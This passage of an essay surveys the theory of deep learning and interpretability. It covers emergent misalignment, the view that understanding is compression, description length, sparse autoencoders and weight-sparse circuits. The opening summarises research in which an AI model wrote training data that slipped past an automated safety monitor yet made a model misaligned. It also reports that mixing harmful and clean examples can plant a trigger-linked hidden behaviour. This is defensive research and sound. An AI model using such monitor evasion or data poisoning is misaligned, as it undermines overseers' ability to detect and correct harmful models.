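What a network learns also depends on why the examples appear to have been written, not just on their content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

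Inspecting training data may not reveal that it will make a model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (late 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues had an AI model write training data that would pass an automated safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. It succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. The researchers did this to find gaps in the monitor, and never deployed the resulting models.

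Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmful examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden behaviour once the researchers added clean examples. The behaviour appeared mainly when a prompt contained a particular trigger. People look for the cause of an allergy in a similar way. Someone who always eats peanuts with bread can't tell which one causes the rash, but a few meals of bread alone, with no rash, point to the peanuts. Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model that works in this way. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger, so training links the behaviour to the trigger.

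The effect of a training example depends on the rest of the dataset, so being able to read the data is less of an advantage than it seemed. Someone could judge every example correctly on its own and still be wrong about what a network will learn from the whole set.

### Explanations after the event

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* later offered one explanation for the spread of misbehaviour. It reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. This resembles the bias toward simple, strong patterns in linear networks. But what counts as simple here depends on what the model had already learned, which nobody can determine from the new examples.

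*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces broad misalignment to the original language model. Before any fine-tuning, a few directions in the model's activations were already connected with a bad character, and four unrelated kinds of harmful data shared them. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added them to the original model, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. Removing the same directions from the weight changes made almost no difference.

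This is strong causal evidence for one model, but it relies more on interpretability than on a theory of training, because the researchers had to look inside the network to find what the new data would activate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. It reports that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict some of the detail of how well the model would behave on them afterwards.

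A theory of training will have to predict more than the overall rate of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that scored the same on a common test of misalignment but misbehaved in different ways.

### Is a full theory possible, or worth having?

Some object that able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheaper and quicker than those in most sciences, and that many more people now work on the problem. Major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These points fairly answer the claim that failure so far proves a theory impossible, but they give little reason to expect success soon.

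Others think that today's language models are too far from anything theorists can solve. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but they think "local theories" of its parts can be useful sooner. Their best example is the rule for carrying learning rates from small networks to large ones. *Quick paper review*, a critical response, argues that people could have found this rule by experiment or from simple toy models. It adds that engineers say such academic theories have not helped them with language models. The reviewer thinks the case that there will be some theory is stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful.

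Another objection is that the explanation for deep learning lies in the data, so researchers need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues say that both are necessary, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Its absence may be the most serious gap. A commenter on *Quick paper review* points out that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, yet nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks. Without a way to measure how similar tasks are, researchers can't use a theory to predict which other behaviours training on insecure code will affect.

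Some people expect AI to work out how neural networks learn before humans do. Simon and colleagues think that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and that human oversight will require a theory humans can follow. The second claim doesn't depend on their prediction about how AI will develop, because people who want to supervise AI systems would have a use for a theory they could understand even if AI discovered it.

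The reviewer's most important objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of explaining the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely concede this when they leave such questions to interpretability. For instance, a theorist might find a strong link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia in the hospital records, and expect a network to learn it early. That would be a good reason to look for the dangerous rule in the hospital's network, but it would not show that the network had learned it.

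## Is understanding the same thing as compression?

People have often hoped for short explanations. Gurushankar and Grover limited the length of a repair program, Gao and Ganguli wanted simple models, and Lillicrap and Kording preferred the training recipe because they assumed people need compact descriptions. Some people go further and say that to understand something is to compress it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote in *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005) that "comprehension is compression".

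### Why prediction saves space

Someone who sees no pattern in these twenty digits has to remember them all:

1 1 2 3 5 8 3 1 4 5 9 4 3 7 0 7 7 4 1 5

Each digit after the second is the last digit of the sum of the two before it. For example, 5 and 8 make 13, so the next digit is 3. Anyone who knows this needs to remember only the rule and the two 1s at the start. The saving grows with the length of the sequence. A million digits take up about 3.3 million bits, but a program of fewer than 60 characters, or 480 bits, can print them.

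Predictions that are only usually right also save space. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, imagine someone who has to report every hour whether it is raining. Without a forecast, a day's reports take 24 bits. Suppose the sender and receiver agree that each hour has a 90 per cent chance of being like the last. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, and a good code uses about that many bits to report it. An hour without a change then takes 0.15 bits and a change takes 3.3, so a day on which rain starts once and stops once takes about 10 bits. If both knew that every day had a single six-hour band of rain, the sender would only need to report the starting hour, which takes fewer than 5 bits.

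### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin applies this measure to science by treating a theory as a program that calculates observations. A theory can always just list the observations, but it is then as long as they are, so he does not count it as an explanation. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who pointed out in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, but that the equation is extremely complex if the points are random.

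Most sequences have no short program that produces them, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of a given length has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence.

The measure also depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-letter command for the million digits above, their complexity in that language would be one letter. The complexities measured in two general-purpose languages can differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for gigabytes of data, but it can matter a great deal for short sequences. In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (2002), Chaitin admits that the usual assumption that the choice of language is not too important is "debatable".

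Nobody can write a program that calculates the complexity of every sequence. Suppose somebody had one that was 10,000 bits long. They could add a few lines that go through all sequences in order and print the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. The whole program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a sequence that only a program longer than a million bits can print.

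Chaitin proved that no mathematical theory can prove a program is the shortest for its output if the program is much longer than the theory. He measures a theory's length by the program that generates all its theorems. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people who think trained networks are impossible to understand should look for a proof. Standard mathematics has only a few pages of axioms, so by Chaitin's result it cannot prove that a particular large file of weights has no short description. A different kind of proof might still be possible, since an explanation doesn't have to reproduce every weight.

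The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin accepts too narrow a range of descriptions. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has nearly the highest possible complexity, because a program that reproduces it can do little better than list the results. But someone who knows that the coin was fair already knows almost everything worth knowing about the record.

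### Fewer facts to accept

Some philosophers connect explanation with economy without counting bits. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) asked why it helps to know that a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use this knowledge to derive the law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman argued that if they could derive nothing else, they would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same mechanics also explains how fast gases diffuse, how much heat they absorb, how planets orbit and how bodies fall. On Friedman's account, people then understand the world better because they have fewer independent facts to accept.

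Friedman denied that being able to expect something is the same as understanding it. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain why the storm happens. Someone with the barometer readings could shorten a record of past storms by noting only the cases where the barometer was wrong, and still not know what causes storms. Chaitin could reply that a theory of the atmosphere would save more space, because it would also cover the wind and the barometer. This is reasonable, but it brings him close to Friedman's view that economy has to extend across many phenomena.

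It is hard to say what counts as one fact, because anyone can join four laws with "and" to make a single sentence. Friedman counted a law as one only if nobody could split it into parts that people might have separate grounds to accept. Philip Kitcher criticised this solution, and in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (Kitcher, 1989) he counted patterns of argument instead. On his view, science increases understanding when it derives many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. The patterns have to be demanding, because "start with some premises and deduce a conclusion" fits every valid argument. The dispute continues in *Explanation = unification?*, where Roche and Sober show that a change to Friedman's theory can meet Kitcher's original objection, but raise a new one of their own.

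Kitcher describes a party trick in which somebody seems to knot a telephone cord around a pair of scissors. The victim can easily free the scissors by starting with a certain twist, but may otherwise struggle for hours. A complete record of the victim's moves would be long and would explain only how one tangle arose. The fact that the scissors come free only if the victim starts with the right twist is much shorter to state, and it explains every failure.

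### What a person can work out from a little

By Wilkenfeld's definition in *Understanding as Compression*, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a smaller description length. Which information is useful depends on the situation. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help in a logic exam.

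A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorised a proof about a system of logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and works out the rest. People with good memories are not at a disadvantage under this definition of understanding, because they can memorise a multiplication table and also know how to work it out by repeated addition.

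Wilkenfeld gives an example of 22 measurements scattered around a simple curve. A complicated curve that follows their random errors can describe those 22 points more briefly than the simple curve plus a list of every error. Wilkenfeld accepts the awkward consequence that, by his definition, the complicated curve then gives a better understanding of those points. The simple curve is better for predicting new measurements, which is usually what people want. Queloz and Beckmann account for this by holding that people aim for a short description of future data, although they have only past data to learn from.

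### Kepler and the stenographer

Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws: each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets further from the Sun take longer to orbit it. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with an imaginary stenographer who also makes Brahe's tables much shorter, by rewriting them in shorthand, but learns nothing about planets.

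Kepler found patterns in the planets' motion, so his laws also apply to planets he didn't know about. His third law gives the length of a planet's year as √(*a*³) Earth years, where *a* is the planet's average distance from the Sun divided by the Earth's. Uranus, which astronomers did not recognise as a planet until 1781, has an *a* of about 19.2, so its year should last about 84 Earth years, and it does. The stenographer found patterns in the notation, so the shorthand would be useful for other books in the same notation but could not predict the length of Uranus's year.

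A zip program is like the stenographer. It looks for repeated strings and gives common symbols shorter codes. In the sequence above, it would find that the same 60 digits repeat. A program that stores those 60 digits and prints them repeatedly needs fewer than 90 characters. That is slightly more than the program that uses the addition rule needs, but the difference is negligible compared with 3.3 million bits. If the sequence starts with 2 and 1 instead, however, the stored digits are useless, while someone who knows the rule can continue with 3, 4, 7 and 1.

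Queloz and Beckmann do not conclude that the zip program understands nothing. It has found real patterns in the file, and researchers have even used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data, though the results were noisy. In their view, compression always depends on some structure, so what matters is which structure. They define understanding as having a model that represents how the parts of a subject depend on one another and makes prediction and compression possible. Compression is the "shadow" of such a model, and different models can achieve about the same compression.

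A memorised formula is a harder case, because it can be about the right subject without giving its user much understanding. Someone who has only learned √(*a*³) by heart can calculate the length of any planet's year. Applied to Jupiter's moon Io, which is 0.0028 times as far from Jupiter as the Earth is from the Sun, the formula gives 1.3 hours. Io actually takes about 42 hours. Newton's theory explains the error, because the time also depends on the mass of the central body, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Knowing this doesn't make the formula any shorter, but it does let someone tell when the formula will fail.

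### Short for a machine, usable by a person

Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and all the other connectives of basic logic with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke. A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

Queloz and Beckmann write "A if and only if B" with twelve letters, although six are enough:

(A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B))

They argue that the stroke makes more work than it saves, because it shortens the list of symbols but lengthens the reasoning. This is true for someone working by hand. But a computer could translate between the two notations with a few lines of code, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a long proof would be almost the same in both. The important difference is how easily people can read and use them. Wilkenfeld similarly points out that a computer might store a proof efficiently as a pattern of symbols, but hardly anyone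 could remember it that way. His definition counts only what a person could use to reconstruct the proof.

Running time is an even clearer difference between machines and people. Chaitin deliberately ignores how long a program takes to run. By his measure, the self-taught version of AlphaGo is very simple for its size, because the complete instructions for making it are short. Yet nobody understands the network, even with those instructions. This is a strong reason to think that understanding is not the same thing as compression, at least when compression is measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

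A description can compress data greatly and still be too long for a person to understand. Suppose a correct theory of the brain filled a million pages and replaced a trillion pages of recordings. Chaitin would have to call this a millionfold compression, though he also writes that laws too complicated for people to comprehend have no value. Wilkenfeld argues that when we say a person understands something, we can't mean that they hold a theory too complicated to keep in mind.

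But people don't usually hold a whole theory in mind. Many people understand heat as the motion of molecules without remembering the equations of statistical mechanics, because they know the general principles and can work out or look up the details. Someone could understand the million pages in the same way if a few principles organised them. Without such principles, the theory could be correct but no single person would understand it. Wilkenfeld leaves open whether an institution might understand it.

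Lillicrap and Kording's premise is therefore plausible if it applies to what one person has to hold in mind at once. The complete description of a network doesn't have to be short, since people can look up details when they need them. A compact description also isn't always enough for understanding, as with the instructions for the Go network.

### Why people want explanations they can teach

Queloz and Beckmann think limited memory only partly explains why people prefer short explanations, because a person can remember and use a fairly complicated model. They trace the stronger preference for a few clear principles to social life.

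People often have to decide whether to trust a pilot or a doctor, and whom to learn from, but they rarely see enough of someone's work to judge it directly. Asking the person to explain a principle, or to predict what would happen in an unfamiliar case, is quicker and often more reliable than examining past results. Experts therefore need explanations they can give in a conversation, and teachers need ones that students can take in.

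Queloz and Beckmann offer this as a philosophical hypothesis, without experiments that separate the effects of memory from those of teaching. It fits the fact that some expertise is hard to put into words. A chess grandmaster may judge a position well without being able to state a rule, and Queloz and Beckmann count this as understanding too. But teaching cannot be the full explanation, because Go players have not found a short way to pass on their skill, so a subject must also have short principles for people to find.

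### Could an AI system understand a network that people cannot?

Training can reward a network for accurate predictions without rewarding it for being easy to explain. Queloz and Beckmann expect this to produce what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for people to remember, check or teach. They think many current neural networks have this kind of understanding. Their definition applies to any cognitive system, so an AI system could in principle understand another network through a model that no person could follow. Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a state of persons and thinks researchers who try to build computers that understand are usually trying to imitate human understanding.

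Accurate prediction alone would not be good evidence of such understanding, because a copy of the network predicts all its answers. An AI system that understood the network should be able to do more, such as predict the effect of changing the weights without running the altered network. Queloz and Beckmann also look for success on difficult new cases and for mistakes that follow a pattern. People could check all of this without following the system's explanation.

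In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hope that people will not have to rely on such tests. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new data, and call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true, which is a reason to want it to be true but not evidence that it is. The network that adds modulo 113 supports the conjecture, since people can follow its algorithm with school trigonometry. The algorithms of networks that recognise photographs or write text may be harder to understand because, even if training favours simple patterns, what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person.

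People would not understand a network just because they could consult an AI system that did. Wilkenfeld says that someone who knows only which button starts a program, or whom to ask for an answer, understands very little. A hospital might ask an AI system whether its pneumonia network would send asthma patients home, then check the answer by testing the network on old records. If the system's answers were consistently right, the hospital would have a good reason to trust the system, much as patients trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. But another doctor can usually check a doctor's reasoning, whereas no person could check the AI system's.

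## Can the shortness of an explanation be measured, and can short ones be found?

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program for every sequence, so researchers who want to compare explanations by length need a more practical measure. One is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives it in this form:

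L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

L is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the number of bits needed to state a model. The second is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model, which mainly means correcting the model's mistakes. The best model has the smallest total. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) describes the principle as a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity.

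In interpretability, the network's behaviour is the data and the explanation is the model. Suppose a network like the one for pneumonia decides whether each of 1,024 patients should go home. Listing its answers takes 1,024 bits, one per patient. A rule can replace the list if it is followed by corrections, which name the patients for whom the rule and the network disagree. Each character of the rule takes 8 bits, and naming one patient out of 1,024 takes 10.

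| Explanation | Length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every answer | 1,024 bits | none | 1,024 bits |
| "age<65" | 48 bits | 60 patients, 600 bits | 648 bits |
| "age<65 or asthma" | 128 bits | 12 patients, 120 bits | 248 bits |
| The same rule with 12 more conditions of 10 characters each | 1,088 bits | none | 1,088 bits |

The rule that mentions asthma is longer than the rule about age alone, but its total description is shorter because it needs far fewer corrections. The exact rule gives a longer total than a plain list. Under this principle, it is therefore better to leave exceptions out of the rule when covering them would add more bits than it removes. Every exception adds the same 10 bits, though a doctor would care much more about a patient the network unexpectedly sends home than about one it unexpectedly keeps in.

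This calculation covers only the network's answers. Researchers who also want to describe the steps inside the network have to decide what else to count as data, and they have made different choices.

### Features priced in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, took a network's activations as the data. They used the principle to score sparse autoencoders. They imagined sending the activations to a friend who has a dictionary of *D* features. Each message says which features are active and how strongly. If *n* features are active and each strength takes 7 bits, the message takes about

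n × (7 + log₂ D)

bits. One autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token, so a message takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the autoencoder recovers only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations. It also leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. At 7 bits a number, the autoencoder saves as many bits as the dictionary takes up after about 34,000 tokens, so the dictionary's size hardly matters for a large body of text.

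Researchers usually reward autoencoders for using as few features as possible. Taken to the extreme, this would produce a dictionary with an entry for every possible passage, so that one feature would always be enough. But naming one entry in such a huge dictionary takes many bits. For passages of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the formula gives about 2,006 bits (the paper prints 13,993), more than the ordinary autoencoder needs.

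Counting bits can also show when a feature is superfluous. Suppose a quarter of pictures contain something red and a quarter contain something round, independently of each other. With one feature for each property, an efficient code takes 1.62 bits a picture. An autoencoder could instead have three features: "red and round", "red only" and "round only". Fewer features would be active on average, but coding the three separately would take 1.73 bits. If red things were usually round, so that a fifth of pictures had both properties and a twentieth had each one alone, the three features would take only 1.29 bits and would be worth having.

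Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and compared those with equal errors. The ones with the fewest active features had learned nearly whole digits, and the ones with the most had learned small fragments. The shortest description used pen strokes, which can be combined into many different digits. It is encouraging that the shortest description also looks sensible to people, although the researchers judged that by eye.

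Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computations using as few active neurons as autoencoder features. For some networks, researchers may therefore be able to trace circuits without first learning a new dictionary of features.

### Explanations that work as proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations more strictly, by using them to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Anyone can measure such a network's accuracy without understanding it, by trying all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, but someone who knows how the network works should be able to check its accuracy with less effort.

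Each network has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets 3.44 times as much attention as the integer just below it. At that ratio, the 63 in a list with one 63 and three 62s still gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. One uses the fact that attention only mixes its inputs. If the network is right about certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about lists that combine them, so far fewer lists need checking. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation.

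| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many values someone would still have to look up to describe the network completely if the explanation is right. Trying every list explains nothing, so it leaves 64 scores to look up for each of the 2²⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ in total. Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, those that simplified a network less drastically tended to guarantee a higher accuracy.

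Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, proof length counts the work of checking. The instructions for training a Go network are short, but carrying them out takes so much computing that they would not give a short proof about how the network plays.

The shorter proofs guaranteed much lower performance than the networks achieved, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small terms of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Such errors can grow as they pass through several stages of a network. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation people could follow for why the errors do not build up, in which case an explanation can be right about the main mechanism and still guarantee very little about performance.

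Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, applied the same standard to the "pizza" networks, which add modulo 59. Earlier researchers knew what the middle layer of neurons received and what it produced, but they had checked this step by running every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve with thin rectangles, as students do when they first learn about integrals. For each frequency,

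Σ widthᵢ × [cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)]₊ × cos(wc + 2φᵢ) ≈ ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where [ ]₊ means that negative values become zero. Neuron *i* supplies one rectangle and has its own angle φᵢ. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. When *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, the exact area is 0.667. Twelve neurons with evenly spaced angles would give 0.715, and 24 would give 0.678.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons shared four frequencies, and the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent. But without trying every input, they could prove only that the error was below a bound of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. This bound is still informative, since a bound of 100 per cent or more would guarantee nothing.

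They also found that, overall, the network's scores fitted the "clock" formula better than the pizza formula, although its main mechanism was the pizza. Most neurons carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which the explanation had left out. This wave helped when the two numbers were on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza procedure is unreliable. Activity that looks like noise under one explanation may be part of the mechanism, and only further research can show whether it is.

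### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to shorten the description of the weights themselves. They split each table of weights into simple parts that add up to the original. Each part reads one pattern of activations and writes another. For a table of 768 by 3,072 weights, each part takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with 2.4 million for the whole table.

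The method looks for parts such that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. This test is stricter than removing them all at once, because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both count as necessary.

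The strict rule also prevents a kind of cheating. Without it, somebody could invent a separate part for each training example that reproduces the model's output on only that example. One part would then be enough to explain any example, but the parts together would just be a list of memorised answers.

Two 2025 versions of this approach dealt mainly with toy models. For the 2026 version, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the parts against random removals and the most damaging removals they could find. They split up a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out only the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Naming 205 parts out of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits, though a reader would also have to know what each part does.

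With all the parts in place, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the parts that the method marked as important, it did about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. Some combinations of the "unimportant" parts also mattered. When the researchers searched for harmful removals among them, the removals found after 20 steps changed the output noticeably, and those found after 320 steps changed it drastically.

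Bushnaq and colleagues would like their parts to withstand such searches better, but they doubt that complete resistance is a sensible goal, because many unused parts have tiny effects that matter only if someone removes the wrong combination. They suggest asking whether a description holds for the changes people are likely to make. For example, they edited a single part by hand to change which emoticons the model predicted.

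They also question whether a short list of weights is a good stand-in for what they want, a short description of the computation, because a few parts may interact in complicated ways. They say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

### Short in which language?

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general standard for explanations. People should be able to describe each part of a network by itself, the descriptions should combine into a description of the whole, and the total should be as short as it can be while staying faithful to the network. A scientist with noisy data has to balance errors against length, but interpretability researchers have the exact network. They can first decide how much error to accept, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

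The limit applies to every part as well as to the final output. Otherwise, someone could describe each part as "a mathematical function", which would be short and true but useless. A description must have enough detail for someone to rebuild the part approximately.

Their example is a small network that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or connecting wire in a diagram of the network.

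| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Two branches, with an unnecessary link between them | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| Two branches without the link | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The diagrams with two branches have more pieces but save enough weights to be shorter overall. Removing the link also makes the network easier to understand, because a reader can study how it identifies colours without thinking about animals.

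But a shorter diagram is not always easier to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues also count the bits needed to explain its parts to a person. Removing the link saved 80 bits, but if the new parts had taken 100 more bits to explain, the full explanation would have been 20 bits longer. This second count depends on what the person already knows and wants. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have studied it much less than the first.

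They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people find easier to understand. If the code correctly ranks networks by how easy they are to understand, shortening the diagram is guaranteed to improve the explanation. But the researcher who designs the code has to supply that ranking, so a count of bits is objective only once the code has been chosen.

### Training a network to be simple

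Researchers can also train a network to have a short description. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code this way at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

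They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each, removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) was to close quoted text in Python with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. OpenAI reports that the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and that deleting the circuit's few connections makes the model fail.

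Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result is high enough. Long lists should therefore cause mistakes, because extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is the kind of understanding Gao and Ganguli asked for, because it let the researchers predict the mistake before running the model.

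These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger also makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models offered a better compromise, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits easy to understand once a model had more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. In November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge. A follow-up post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train special models a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

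The team also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They regard the result as preliminary.

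It is less certain that the small circuits show what the intact models do. Drori repeated the main experiments in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". This objection is serious because Geng and colleagues showed that a circuit can behave differently once the parts around it are gone.

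### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights, so they did not have to choose tasks. They removed one weight, found where the model's predictions changed, and asked an AI model to write a short Python rule for when the weight matters. One rule picked out the words "import" and "from". They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter.

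They tested the rules on new text, leaving out weights that were already zero. Reliable rules existed for 15 per cent of the weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in a sparse model of short stories. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Even a successful rule is only a partial explanation, because it describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does.

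The language used to write the rules affects these figures. The rules could easily describe nearby tokens, but not whether a phrase refers to a person, so a weight that detects this would fail the test even though its job is easy to state in English. Pass rates also differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which AI model wrote the rules. The sparse models always did better than the ordinary ones, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

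*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each of the five layers in its model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active at a time. This kind of simplicity seems to require less extra model size than limiting the weights does. Korznikov et al. estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 without losing performance requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide.

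In one test, the model read that a hungry boy called Jack was looking for something to do, and predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to produce 95 per cent of that probability. The rest of the model still produced about 20 per cent of it without them, so the short description misses something. The researchers tried 15 more predictions, and for 14 of them they found circuits of 50 neurons or fewer that did equally well. The median size was 12 neurons.

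They also used the model to compare two methods of recovering its neurons from its activity. A sparse autoencoder, which only rebuilds a layer's output, recovered neurons with an average similarity of 0.47 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, scored 0.71. Researchers who want to know how a layer works seem to do better by compressing how it turns input into output than by compressing its output alone.

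### What remains of Lillicrap and Kording's doubt?

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that people could find a compact, understandable description of a capable network's trained weights. Researchers now have short descriptions of how small networks pick the largest of four numbers, add numbers around a circle (as on a clock), match quotation marks and count brackets. But a few lines of code can do any of these tasks, and Lillicrap and Kording's doubt was about complex ones.

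The circuits in the story model are closer to ordinary language, but each explains only one prediction. If a million predictions needed a million different circuits, the complete set would not be a short description of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole behaviours, but are not sure their parts are reliable enough.

The comparison between the story models is harder to reconcile with Lillicrap and Kording's argument. In the sparse model, 9.6 per cent of the weights had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 per cent in the ordinary model. The complexity of the world cannot explain that difference, because both models had the same architecture and learned from the same stories. At least some of the difficulty comes from how engineers train networks, and they may be able to reduce it if they accept the trade-offs.

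No method has yet produced a short and faithful account of everything even a small language model does. Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". But when researchers find no simple description, one may still exist in a description language they haven't tried.

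## What should interpretability research aim for on each view?

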